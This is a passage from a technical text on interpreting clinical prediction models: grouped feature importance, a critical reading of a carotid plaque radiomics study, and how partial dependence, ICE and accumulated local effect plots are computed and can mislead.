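This corresponds to reading a patient's value off a risk curve. To summarise a group over all n patients, one can take a norm, which measures the typical size of the contribution regardless of its sign:

‖f⁽ʲ⁾‖ = √( (1/n) Σᵢ f⁽ʲ⁾(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)² )

The norm is only meaningful if each group's contributions average zero across patients. Suppose one feature group adds +1 to half the patients' scores and −1 to the rest, while another adds −1 to everyone's. Both have a norm of 1, but the second group does nothing to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Subtracting each group's average first would reduce the second group's norm to zero.

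Even with that correction, the norm shows how far a group moves the scores, not whether it moves them in the right direction, because its formula does not use the patients' outcomes. To find out how much a model's accuracy depends on a group, researchers have to remove the group or shuffle its values and measure how much the accuracy drops.

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, compared several ways of measuring the importance of feature groups. They simulated 1,000 observations with three groups of ten features and trained a Gaussian SVM to predict a continuous outcome. Group B was almost an exact copy of group A. Group C was independent of both and had a smaller effect on the outcome.

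| Change in prediction error | Group A | Group B (near copy of A) | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction from using this group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |
| Increase after refitting without this group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Increase after shuffling this group's values | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Shapley value | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |

Refitting without A does not reduce performance because B can replace it, even though A is one of the two best single groups. Shuffling A does reduce performance because the fitted model still relies on both. The Shapley value averages what a group adds to every possible combination of the others, so neither copy scores zero. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe the same problem with refitting for single features and also propose a Shapley value to solve it. A hospital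 deciding whether it can stop collecting a set of measurements needs the refitting result. Someone checking what an existing model uses would learn more from shuffling. The norm also describes an existing model, but when two groups overlap, it depends on how the fit happened to split their shared contribution.

The number of features in a group also affects its ranking. Au and colleagues simulated a group of six features, two of them useful, and a group of two features, one of them useful. All three useful features had the same effect, and the larger group came out about twice as important. Some researchers divide importance by the number of features, which would put the smaller group first. Au and colleagues point out that a user may still prefer the larger group because it contains more information.

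In another simulation, the researchers gave three groups equal effects but varied how strongly the features within each group were correlated. All the importance measures ranked groups with weakly correlated features lower, particularly when the model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The researchers suggest that the models themselves may have learned unequal effects.

### The carotid plaque study

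Fatty deposits, or plaques, in the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, can lead to a stroke. *CRESTOMICS* (Kulkarni, Lal and colleagues, 2026) used a group-kernel model to classify plaques as high or low risk from ultrasound images. The 500 patients came from CREST-2, a clinical trial of stroke prevention. All had a carotid artery narrowed by at least 70%, but none had symptoms.

The images were first turned into numbers, an approach called radiomics. Software computed 102 features of each plaque:

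- 9 described its shape.
- 18 were first-order features, which summarise how bright the pixels are without regard to their position.
- 75 described texture. Of these, 24 came from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), which counts how often two grey levels occur next to each other. The rest came from four similar methods, abbreviated GLDM, GLRLM, GLSZM and NGTDM.

Kulkarni and colleagues then selected ten features with an elastic net, a penalised linear model that drops weak features. They grouped the ten by type, gave each group a Gaussian kernel and fitted the weights with a group penalty. Sixty of the 500 plaques (12%) counted as high-risk, so the researchers gave that class extra weight in the fit.

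The loss function in this model, coherence loss, comes from Zhang, Dai and Jordan (2012), in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods*. For a plaque with label y (+1 for high risk, −1 for low risk), it is

ℓ(y, f(x)) = log(1 + e^((1 − y f(x))/σ)) / log(1 + e^(1/σ))

The product y f(x) is positive when the score has the correct sign. An ordinary SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which falls linearly until y f(x) reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Coherence loss approaches the hinge loss as σ approaches 0. If y f(x) is less than 1, both exponentials become very large and the two logarithms are close to (1 − y f(x))/σ and 1/σ, so their ratio is close to 1 − y f(x). If y f(x) is greater than 1, the exponential in the numerator approaches 0, and so does the loss.

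Kulkarni and colleagues set σ to 1, which is far from the limit σ → 0, where the coherence loss becomes the hinge loss. At y f(x) = 1, the coherence loss is 0.53 with σ = 1 and 0.07 with σ = 0.1, while the hinge loss is 0. With σ = 1, the coherence loss is the logistic regression loss, shifted by one unit and rescaled.

Coherence loss has an advantage over hinge loss in that its scores correspond to probabilities. Zhang and colleagues derive the conversion, which for σ = 1 is

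p = (1 + e^(f−1)) / (2 + e^(f−1) + e^(−f−1))

However, the score is not a log-odds. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 78%, whereas a log-odds of 2 corresponds to 88%. Raising the score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 1.8, but raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies them by 2.3. The same group contribution can therefore change the odds by a different factor in different patients, unlike in a GAM with a logit link. The extra weight on high-risk plaques would also push the probabilities too high, and Kulkarni and colleagues do not report calibration.

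### Accuracy on 50 plaques

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the models on 450 plaques and tested them on the other 50.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-kernel model | 0.95 | 97.2% | 88.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 0.94 | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.93 | 96.4% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.93 | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| GAM | 0.92 | 96.8% | 84.4% |
| Linear SVMs (two versions) | 0.90 | 96.0% | 79.5% |

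They conclude that their model outperforms all the others, but the test set is too small to show that. If the proportion of high-risk plaques was the same as in the full data, the test set contained only six of them, and calling every plaque low-risk would be 88% accurate. Each misclassified plaque lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and missing one of the six high-risk plaques would lower a perfect F1 to 91%.

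The averages and standard deviations in the paper are consistent with testing five versions of each model, one per cross-validation fold, on the same 50 plaques. That would be 250 predictions per model. The group-kernel model and the Gaussian SVM each got seven wrong, and logistic regression got ten.

The differences in AUROC are just as fragile. Six high-risk and 44 low-risk plaques form 264 pairs, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to fewer than three pairs. An AUROC of 0.95 in a sample like this has a standard error of about 0.06, by a common approximation. Comparing the models on the same plaques cancels some of this error, but probably not enough to separate 0.95 from 0.94 or 0.93. The paper's standard deviations, 0.01 to 0.03, are smaller because they reflect only changes in the training data. Its significance tests have the same limitation if they compare the five versions.

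The effect of the group penalty is also unclear. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the GAM's lower score to its lack of such a penalty, but the GAM also had a different loss function and did not let features within a group interact. They do not report refitting the group-kernel model without the penalty, which would have tested its effect directly. The elastic net had already discarded 92 of the 102 features, so the penalty had little left to remove. Because an elastic net is linear, it may also have discarded features with a U-shaped relationship to risk, which a kernel model could have used. That could partly explain why logistic regression did nearly as well.

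The largest limitation is that "high-risk" here means Gray-Weale type I or II, a visual grade of how dark the plaque looks on ultrasound, rather than that the patient later had a stroke. A specialist can assign this grade by looking at the same image, and predicting it accurately does not show that the model can predict strokes. Kulkarni and colleagues list the prediction of clinical outcomes as future work. It would have been useful to compare the model with one that used only the plaque's median grey level, a simple measure of brightness that they already had for every patient.

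### Why texture came first

Kulkarni and colleagues ranked the groups by the norm of their contributions. GLCM texture came first, followed by first-order features, GLRLM and GLDM. They conclude that texture is more strongly associated with clinical risk than first-order features are, even though the Gray-Weale grade is based on brightness.

This ranking has other possible explanations. Some GLCM features measure brightness as well as texture, such as the joint average, which is a mean grey level. The researchers also adjusted the contrast of every image before computing the features, using a method that evens out brightness between regions, which may have weakened the first-order features. If the GLCM group contained more of the ten selected features than the other groups, its size could also have raised its norm.

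The norm may be misleading because the model has no intercept. Most plaques are low-risk and should get a negative score, so any constant shift has to come from the feature groups. The paper's formula does not subtract each group's average, so a group could rank highly partly because it lowers every plaque's score. Refitting without the GLCM group would have shown whether the model's predictions depend on those features.

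### Plotting a group of several features

The paper also shows a partial dependence plot for each group. In an additive model, the plot for a single feature has the same shape as the feature's own curve. The contribution of a group of two features is a surface, so drawing it as a curve requires a rule for turning two values into one. Kulkarni and colleagues do not describe such a rule in their methods.

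The choice of rule can change the conclusion. Suppose a group has two features and the horizontal axis shows their sum. Patients with values (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same point on the axis, but the group might add 1 to one patient's score and subtract 1 from the other's. A curve that averages these contributions would be flat. Kulkarni and colleagues infer from the NGTDM texture group's flat curve that the group has no apparent relationship with risk. A norm close to zero would be stronger evidence, because positive and negative contributions cannot cancel when they are squared.

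Au and colleagues designed a plot that shows this problem. It uses a weighted sum of a few of the group's features, with weights chosen so that the sum is closely related to the outcome. Each dot represents a patient, with the weighted sum on the horizontal axis and the model's average prediction for that patient's group values on the vertical axis. If the dots form a narrow band, the weighted sum captures most of the group's effect on the prediction. If dots at the same horizontal position are widely scattered, a single curve would hide part of that effect.

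The weights have to take the outcome into account. In a simulation where five of 50 features mattered, Au and colleagues compared their method with one that used only the directions in which the features varied most. The error in recovering the true combination was 0.7 with their method and 1.9 with the other, which gave most weight to features that were highly correlated with each other.

A weighted sum is unnecessary for small groups. A heat map shows the full contribution of two features, as it does for an interaction term in a GA2M. The carotid model had ten features in at least five groups, or at most two per group on average, so a few curves and heat maps could probably have shown much of it exactly.

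## How partial dependence plots are computed

Researchers can draw a partial dependence plot (PDP) for any prediction model, because the method needs only the model's predictions. For an additive model without interaction terms, the plot has the same shape as the model's own risk curve for the plotted feature. For a black-box model, the plot shows an average over patients, and even a full set of plots, one per feature, doesn't show how the features interact in the model.

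### Setting one feature for everyone

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the plot as a way to interpret boosted trees and other black boxes. To draw one for age:

1. Choose a grid of ages, such as 40, 60 and 80.
2. Set every patient's age to 40 and leave all their other features unchanged.
3. Run the model on these altered records and average its predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other ages, then plot the averages against age.

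If F is the model's output, v is the chosen value and rᵢ stands for the rest of patient i's features, the height of the plot at v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(v, rᵢ)

Suppose a model with an intercept of −1 predicts the risk of death from age and blood urea, which rises when the kidneys work poorly. Its age curve is −1 at 40, 0 at 60 and +1 at 80. Its urea curve is −2 at 4 mmol/L, −1 at 6, +1 at 12 and +2 at 25. The table shows the procedure for four invented patients. Scores are in log-odds, and the score at each patient's actual age is in bold.

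| Patient | Actual age | Urea | Age set to 40 | Age set to 60 | Age set to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | −4 | **−3** | −2 |
| B | 40 | 6 | **−3** | −2 | −1 |
| C | 80 | 12 | −1 | 0 | **+1** |
| D | 60 | 25 | 0 | **+1** | +2 |
| Average (PDP) | | | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve scores are for altered records, and in real data some of these may describe combinations of features that never occur.

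One patient's row is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the PDP is the average of these curves. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing them together. In this chart, the letters mark the four patients' curves and the asterisks mark the PDP:

```
log-odds
   +2                          D
   +1               D          C
    0    D          C          *
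   -1    C          *          B
   -2    *          B          A
   -3    B          A
   -4    A

        40         60         80    age
```

The curves are parallel because the model has no interaction terms, so raising age from 40 to 80 adds 2 to everyone's log-odds. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest subtracting each curve's starting value, which makes differences in slope easier to see. Here, that would merge all four curves into one.

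When a model includes interactions, its ICE curves differ in shape. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to predict diabetes from data on 332 people. Its PDP rose with upper-arm skin thickness, a proxy for obesity. The ICE curves showed that the predicted risk stayed flat for many people with thick skin and rose much more for others. The highest curves mostly belonged to younger people, for whom the model was extrapolating at large thicknesses.

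ICE curves can also differ because a flexible model has fitted noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulate 19 datasets in which the feature has no interactions, refit the model to each, and mix their plots with the real one. A viewer then tries to pick out the real plot, which random guessing would do one time in 20. In data from a trial of two depression treatments, the real plot for treatment stood out clearly.

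### Why an additive model's plot matches its risk curve

In an additive model, patient i's score with age set to v is

F(v, rᵢ) = β₀ + f(v) + hᵢ

where f is the age curve and hᵢ is the sum of the patient's other contributions. Averaging over all n patients gives

PD(v) = f(v) + β₀ + (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

The last two terms do not depend on v, so the plot is the age curve plus a constant. If every curve averages zero over the same patients, the hᵢ also average zero and the constant is the intercept. In the example, the age curve has values of −1, 0 and +1, and the PDP has the same values shifted down by 1, to −2, −1 and 0.

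Friedman used this property to draw the curves of a boosted model of income, fitted to 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers. Each tree had only one split, so the model had no interactions and the PDPs described it completely. *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses PDPs to show how the predictions of a GAM for thyroid cancer change with three image features. On the log-odds scale, such plots show the same curves that are already in the model.

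The proof holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated. It would not hold for a simpler plot that averaged the actual predictions for patients of each age. In the example, the simpler plot gives −3 at age 40 (patient B), −1 at 60 (A and D) and +1 at 80 (C). Its line rises twice as steeply as the age curve because the 80-year-old also has higher urea than the 40-year-old. Friedman rejected this kind of plot because it mixes a feature's own effect with the effects of features associated with it.

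### What interaction terms add

Now suppose the model also has an interaction term t(age, urea). The PDP for age becomes

PD(v) = f(v) + (1/n) Σᵢ t(v, uᵢ) + constant

where uᵢ is patient i's urea. The plot therefore includes the interaction's average over the patients' urea values. Any interaction that does not involve age still adds only a constant.

For example, suppose the term t adds 2 to the log-odds at age 80 when urea is above 10, and nothing otherwise. Two of the four patients have urea above 10, so the PDP at 80 rises by 1, from 0 to +1. The term adds 2 for C and D and nothing for A and B, so no patient's score changes by 1. If three of the four had high urea, the plot would rise by 1.5. The average can also hide an interaction that raises some patients' scores and lowers others'.

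The PDP for age in a GA2M can differ from the age curve the software displays, because that curve leaves out the interaction surfaces. The two have the same shape if, at every age, each surface averages zero over the patients' values of the other feature.

### Log-odds or probabilities

The vertical axis can show either log-odds or probabilities. The widely used Python library scikit-learn can plot either the class probability or the model's raw score, according to its guide *Partial dependence plots*. Padmanabhan and colleagues use probabilities in their primer for clinical researchers, which explains a random forest for coronary artery disease. One of their plots shows ST depression, a sign on an exercise electrocardiogram that the heart is short of blood. The average predicted probability rises steeply above 2 mm and levels off at about 70% above 3 mm.

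On a probability axis, the shape of the curve depends on the other features of the patients used for the average, even if the model has no interaction terms. This table uses the original age and urea model with three different groups of patients:

| Patients in the average | Age set to 40 | Age set to 60 | Age set to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four patients | 21% | 35% | 50% |
| Only patients with A's urea (4) | 2% | 5% | 12% |
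| Only patients with D's urea (25) | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The curve steepens with age in the low-urea group and flattens in the high-urea group. In log-odds, all three curves would be parallel straight lines. Two hospitals using the same GAM could therefore draw different age plots just because one treats sicker patients. Averaging the four patients' log-odds first and then converting to probabilities would give another curve, with values of 12%, 27% and 50%.

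The choice of axis also affects how to read ICE curves. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that diverging or crossing curves indicate interactions, but curves can diverge on a probability axis even when the model's log-odds contain no interaction. In this example, patient A's curve rises by 10 percentage points and patient D's by 38. Crossing curves are better evidence of an interaction because converting log-odds to probabilities keeps the patients in the same order at every age, so curves that cross on one axis also cross on the other.

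### Plots for groups of features

Friedman's definition also covers groups of features. The procedure sets the features in the group to chosen values, keeps each patient's other features unchanged and averages the predictions. The plot for two features is a surface, and a grid with ten values per feature takes 100 averages. If the group does not interact with features outside it, the plot equals the group's contribution plus a constant, by the same proof as for a single curve. The scores of additive kernel models, such as the carotid plaque classifier, meet this condition. For black boxes, Friedman recommends grouping features that interact strongly with each other, because the plot then captures their interactions.

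A joint plot also lets readers calculate the size of an interaction. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average prediction is 5. Setting one feature to a certain value changes the average to 10, and setting another changes it to 3. Without an interaction, setting both would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. If the joint plot shows 12, the interaction contributes the remaining 4.

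### Faster calculation for tree ensembles

An explainable boosting machine without interaction terms needs no extra computation, because its plots come directly from its lookup tables. Plots for other models can take a long time to compute. For the hospital readmission data, plotting 100 values of every feature would require about 77 billion predictions.

Friedman proposed a shortcut for decision trees. At a split on the plotted feature, the algorithm follows the branch for the chosen value. At any other split, it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training patients who took it. It then averages the leaf values using these weights. scikit-learn implements this method as "recursion".

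When features are correlated, the shortcut gives only an approximation. Below a split on age, for example, the shares come only from patients in one age range, whose urea levels may be unusual. Liu and colleagues show that two trees with identical predictions can therefore produce different results. They used the shortcut and exact calculation to estimate the average size of the most important terms in 96 benchmark datasets. The shortcut's estimates differed from the exact values by more than 30% in 33 datasets. Exact calculation on a random sample of 100 records produced differences that large in only nine.

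FastPD makes exact calculation practical by going through the patients once and storing counts at each leaf. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) developed a faster method, WOODELF++. They timed both on a fraud dataset with 472,432 records and 397 features, using 100 trees and 100 values per feature. The standard exact method in scikit-learn would have taken an estimated 19 hours. FastPD took 99 seconds and WOODELF++ took 15.

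This speed also removes the need to choose a grid. A tree ensemble's predictions change only at the thresholds where its trees split, so a plot that includes every threshold shows any narrow spike that a grid could miss. WOODELF++ drew such plots for all 397 features in 12 seconds.

### What the curves recover from a black box

One could try to reconstruct a model's predictions by adding up the PDP curves for all its features, as in a GAM. Friedman suggested a version of this as a check, comparing the model's predictions with the sum of two partial dependence functions, one for a group of features and one for all the others. Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) describes when adding the curves gives the best possible result.

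Their theorem applies when the features are independent, so that knowing some of a patient's features says nothing about the others. For each feature j, subtract the model's average prediction from the PDP to get a centred curve cⱼ. Then form the sum

F_add(x) = E[F] + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₘ(xₘ)

No other sum of one-feature curves has a smaller mean squared difference from the model's predictions.

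The proof starts from the fact that, under independence, real 80-year-olds have the same mix of other features as everyone else. The PDP at 80 is therefore also the average prediction for patients who are 80. Let R be what remains of the predictions after subtracting F_add. R averages zero at every age, and the same is true for every value of every other feature. If D is any change to the summed curves, R and D are therefore uncorrelated, and the new error is

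E[(R − D)²] = E[R²] + E[D²]

Any change can only increase the error. R consists entirely of interactions, and the additive share of the model is

R²_add = 1 − E[R²] / Var(F)

For example, suppose a model gives a score of 4 to old patients with high urea and 0 to everyone else, and the four combinations of age and urea are equally common. The average score is 1, and each centred curve is −1 for the lower category and +1 for the higher one. Adding both curves to the average gives −1 for young patients with low urea, 3 for old patients with high urea and 1 for the other two groups. Each sum differs from the model's score by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The variance of the model's scores is 3, so R²_add is 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance is due to interaction.

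The theorem relies on a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 for independent variables. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) credits later work by Stone and by Hooker with extending it to dependent variables, and gives an exact formula for categorical features. When features are dependent, adding up PDPs may no longer give the best additive summary.

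### Testing the curves on real and artificial data

Clinical features are rarely independent, so Selbæk and Hammer tested how well the curves work in practice. They used 13 real datasets, three of them medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and nine artificial designs with known correlations and interactions. They trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and Gaussian support vector machines on each, then added up the curves from each explanation method and measured how much of the variance in the black box's predictions the sum reproduced on held-out data.

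One of the methods was SHAP, which takes the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction and uses Shapley values to divide it among the features. In the example from Liu and colleagues, SHAP would split the interaction of 4 equally between the two features and credit the first with 5 + 2 = 7. SHAP gives a separate value for each patient, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the values of patients with similar measurements to make a curve. They also tested accumulated local effects (ALE), which use only small changes near each patient's real value, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction.

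The table gives the average share of variance reproduced on the real datasets. For the last column, the researchers first multiplied each curve by the number that gave the best overall fit to the training data.

| Method | Curves as drawn | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat PDPs on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. It was slightly worse on all five artificial designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. For a model with no interactions, SHAP and centred PDPs would give the same curves apart from the smoothing. SHAP's advantage on real data probably comes from averaging over patients who actually have each value, so an interaction counts more where it often applies.

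Rescaling the curves cuts SHAP's lead over PDPs from 0.096 to 0.018, which suggests that the PDPs had roughly the right shapes but the wrong heights. Selbæk and Hammer say that leaving the curves at their original height makes the result only 1–2% worse at correlations typical of real data, but that figure comes from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On the real datasets, rescaling improved the result for PDPs by about 15%.

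The damage from correlation also depends on the type of model. With a correlation of 0.85 between all the features, the original PDPs still reproduced 91% of the variance for random forests and 89% for boosted trees, but only 62% for support vector machines and 54% for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the smoother models give more extreme predictions for unrealistic combinations of features, but they did not test this. They also left out one real dataset because the PDPs for its support vector machine did far worse than predicting the average, so the published averages understate how badly PDPs can fail.

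With dependent features, R²_add is no longer an upper limit for additive explanations, and 48% of the other explanation methods' results on the real data exceeded it. The researchers used the probability scale for all yes-or-no outcomes, and on that scale even a GAM with no interaction terms would have an R²_add below 1. Log-odds would avoid this, but some tree ensembles predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. Cutting off the extreme values gave a meaningless R²_add of −2.11 on one dataset.

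Selbæk and Hammer also used the summed curves to predict the actual outcomes. On the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUROC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.895 for the SHAP curves and 0.890 for the PDPs. A spline GAM fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer take this as support for using an accurate black box together with explanations. But the black boxes' advantage over the GAM probably comes largely from interactions, which one-feature curves cannot show.

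## When partial dependence plots mislead

Most mistakes in reading a partial dependence plot (PDP) come from treating it as more than an average of a model's predictions. That average may include predictions for patients who could not exist, and opposite effects in different patients can offset each other. Even an accurate plot only shows how the model's predictions change with a feature, not what would happen to patients if a doctor changed that feature.

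### Impossible patients

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and haematocrit is the percentage of blood volume that those cells take up. They rise and fall together, with haematocrit usually about three times haemoglobin in g/dL. To draw a PDP for haemoglobin, the software sets it to a value such as 8 g/dL for every patient, including those whose haematocrit stays at 42%. The training data contain no patients with that combination, so they can't be used to check the model's prediction for it.

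In an invented example, half the patients are anaemic, with a haemoglobin of 8 and a haematocrit of 24, and the other half have values of 14 and 42. Three models predict a 30% risk for every anaemic patient and 10% for everyone else, so no test on real patients can distinguish the models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin 8, haematocrit 24 (half the patients) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
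| Haemoglobin 14, haematocrit 42 (half the patients) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Haemoglobin 8, haematocrit 42 (no patients) | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Haemoglobin 14, haematocrit 24 (no patients) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **PDP at haemoglobin 8** | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| **PDP at haemoglobin 14** | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Model A uses only haemoglobin, model B uses only haematocrit, and model C combines them. The real patients contribute the same amounts to all three plots, so whether the curve falls, stays flat or rises depends only on the predictions for non-existent patients.

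Fitted models have the same problem. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) scattered 200 points closely around the line x₂ = x₁, set y = x₁ + x₂² and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The PDP for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁ because the average included predictions from a corner with no data (small x₁, large x₂), where the tree overestimated y. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that predictions in such a corner depend mostly on how the learning method extrapolates.

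Partial dependence plots can mislead even when the model predicts accurately. Apley also fitted neural networks to 50 noisy versions of the data. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the maximum possible, yet many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation could not detect the problem because it tests the model only on combinations of predictor values that occur in the data.

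More data may not make a PDP much more accurate when features are correlated. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) used a known function of two features with a correlation of 0.9. When the number of observations rose from 1,250 to 10,000, the mean squared error of the PDP for one of the features fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for well-tuned boosted trees, and from 0.009 to 0.002 for a spline model with interaction terms. The spline model probably extrapolated better because its terms matched the form of the true function.

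Selbæk and Hammer point out that a tree ensemble's predictions cannot exceed the range of its leaf values, which keeps its PDPs at roughly the right scale. This limits the size of the error but not its direction. The predictions of models A and B always stay between 10% and 30%, yet only one of their plots shows an effect of haemoglobin.

Rescaling the curves to fit the model's predictions gives a rough warning of dependence between features. In Selbæk and Hammer's artificial data, the improvement from rescaling grew with the correlation between features. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranged from 4% to 59% depending on the type of model, so its size does not measure the correlation.

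Developers can also deliberately make a PDP look innocuous, as Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, warn.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes each patient's value only slightly. For haemoglobin, the steps are:

1. Divide the range into intervals with equal numbers of patients, such as 8–10, 10–12 and 12–14.
2. For each patient in an interval, predict the outcome with haemoglobin at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
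3. Average these differences within each interval. Suppose the averages are −0.6, −0.3 and 0 in log-odds.
4. Add them up from left to right. The curve is 0 at a haemoglobin of 8, −0.6 at 10, and −0.9 at both 12 and 14.
5. Subtract the curve's average over the patients. Apley's formula gives each patient the value at the upper edge of their interval, so the average is −0.8 and the final curve is +0.8, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

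With K intervals, where interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contains nₖ patients, the height of the curve at the upper edge of interval m is

ALE(zₘ) = Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [F(zₖ, rᵢ) − F(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The inner sum covers the patients in interval k. As in the PDP formula, F is the model's output and rᵢ stands for patient i's other features.

ALE changes a patient's haemoglobin of 9 only to 8 or 10, so the haematocrit stays plausible. Subtracting one prediction from the other also removes what the other features contribute. In Apley's example, x₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels out. A plot that averages the predictions for patients with each value doesn't include this subtraction, so it mixes the effects of x₁ and x₂. The ALE curves were close to the truth in all 50 neural networks. For the boosted trees of Heiß and colleagues, the ALE error fell from 0.047 with 1,250 observations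 to 0.005 with 10,000.

ALE shows how the prediction changes, on average, when patients near a given feature value move slightly up or down. Each part of the curve comes from different patients, so the curve does not show what would happen to one person whose haemoglobin rose from 8 to 14. The curve's height is relative to the average prediction. In a heart disease example, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, report an ALE of 0.018 at age 60 on the probability scale. This is 1.8 percentage points, although they call it "0.018 percent points".

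ALE is fast because it needs only two predictions per patient, however many intervals there are, whereas a PDP with 50 grid values needs 50. Its main drawback is noise, because each average uses only the patients in one interval. With K intervals and n patients, the sampling variance of each average is roughly proportional to K/n, compared with 1/n for a PDP. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies ALE to a model of survival times, uses 20 intervals, which would leave 25 patients in each interval in a study of 500.

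Heiß and colleagues found that, for one feature in well-tuned boosted trees, the variance of the ALE curve rose from 0.034 to 0.094 when they drew it from 250 held-out observations instead of 1,250 training observations. The variance of the PDP rose only from 0.022 to 0.028.

Wide intervals reduce the noise, but the model must again make predictions for impossible patients. In the three-model example, nobody has a haemoglobin between 8 and 14, so a single interval would have to span both values. For model C, ALE would then show the same 12-point rise as the PDP.

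### Interactions that cancel out

Suppose a model's output is x₁ × x₂, and x₂ is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the rest. Setting x₁ to 2 for every patient gives outputs of +2 for half of them and −2 for the rest, which average to zero. The average is zero at every other value of x₁ too, so the PDP is flat, even though each patient's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve has a slope of +1 or −1.

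Clinical features can interact in this way. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT) treatment recommendation and outcome prediction* describes black-box models that estimate how likely patients with walking problems are to have particular operations. Restricted ankle movement may be a reason to lengthen the calf muscles, but its effect may depend on the patient's age, which a PDP for ankle movement cannot show. In the heart disease data of Wright and colleagues, the ICE curves for resting blood pressure show the predicted risk falling for some patients and rising for others as pressure increases from about 100. Above 130, the risk rises for most patients.

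ICE curves show the disagreement, but hundreds of overlapping lines are hard to read, and the plot doesn't identify the feature that separates them. Colouring the lines by a suspected feature can help. Each line also covers the full range of the plotted feature, so it includes the same impossible combinations as the PDP. Drawing each patient's line only over values that are plausible given their other features can avoid this, but someone has to decide what counts as plausible.

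ALE does not solve the cancellation problem. If x₂ is independent of x₁, the positive and negative differences cancel and the ALE curve is flat too. If the features are correlated, the two plots can disagree. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The PDP for x₁ remains flat. Patients with x₁ = z have an average x₂ of ρz, which is also the average slope of the model there. Adding up the slopes gives

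ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2

Apley gives this result without the division by 2 that the definition of ALE requires. When the correlation is positive, the curve is U-shaped, because raising x₁ mostly raises predictions for patients with high x₁ and lowers them for patients with low x₁. Apley thinks the choice between the two curves matters little in practice, since neither should be read without a plot of the interaction.

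### Curves within subgroups

If age separates the ICE curves, separate PDPs for younger and older patients will show both trends. Kleinau and colleagues describe two methods that find such groups automatically. REPID uses a decision tree to divide patients by the shape of their ICE curves for one feature. GADGET looks for regions where several features have few interactions. Smaller groups make the curves noisier, and a search over many possible divisions can find differences due to chance.

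FINCH, a tool built by Kleinau and colleagues, starts from a single case and uses no artificial records. The user picks features that matter for that case, and the tool averages the model's predictions over real records with similar values for those features. It includes the most similar 5% of records, with a minimum of 50, and all near-identical ones. Plots of their distributions let the user judge how similar the records are. In a dataset of 270 patients, the 50-record minimum would be 19% of the total, so the selected patients might not be very similar.

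A plot that uses only real records also mixes the effects of correlated variables, which ALE avoids. In the haemoglobin example, it would show 30% at 8 and 10% at 14 for all three models. Those figures describe the patients correctly, but the plot wouldn't show that model B makes no use of haemoglobin.

### Locally additive models

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (February 2026) introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which build in the subgroups by allowing a feature to have several risk curves. Simple conditions on the other features determine which curve applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, whereas a GAM would average the two curves into one.

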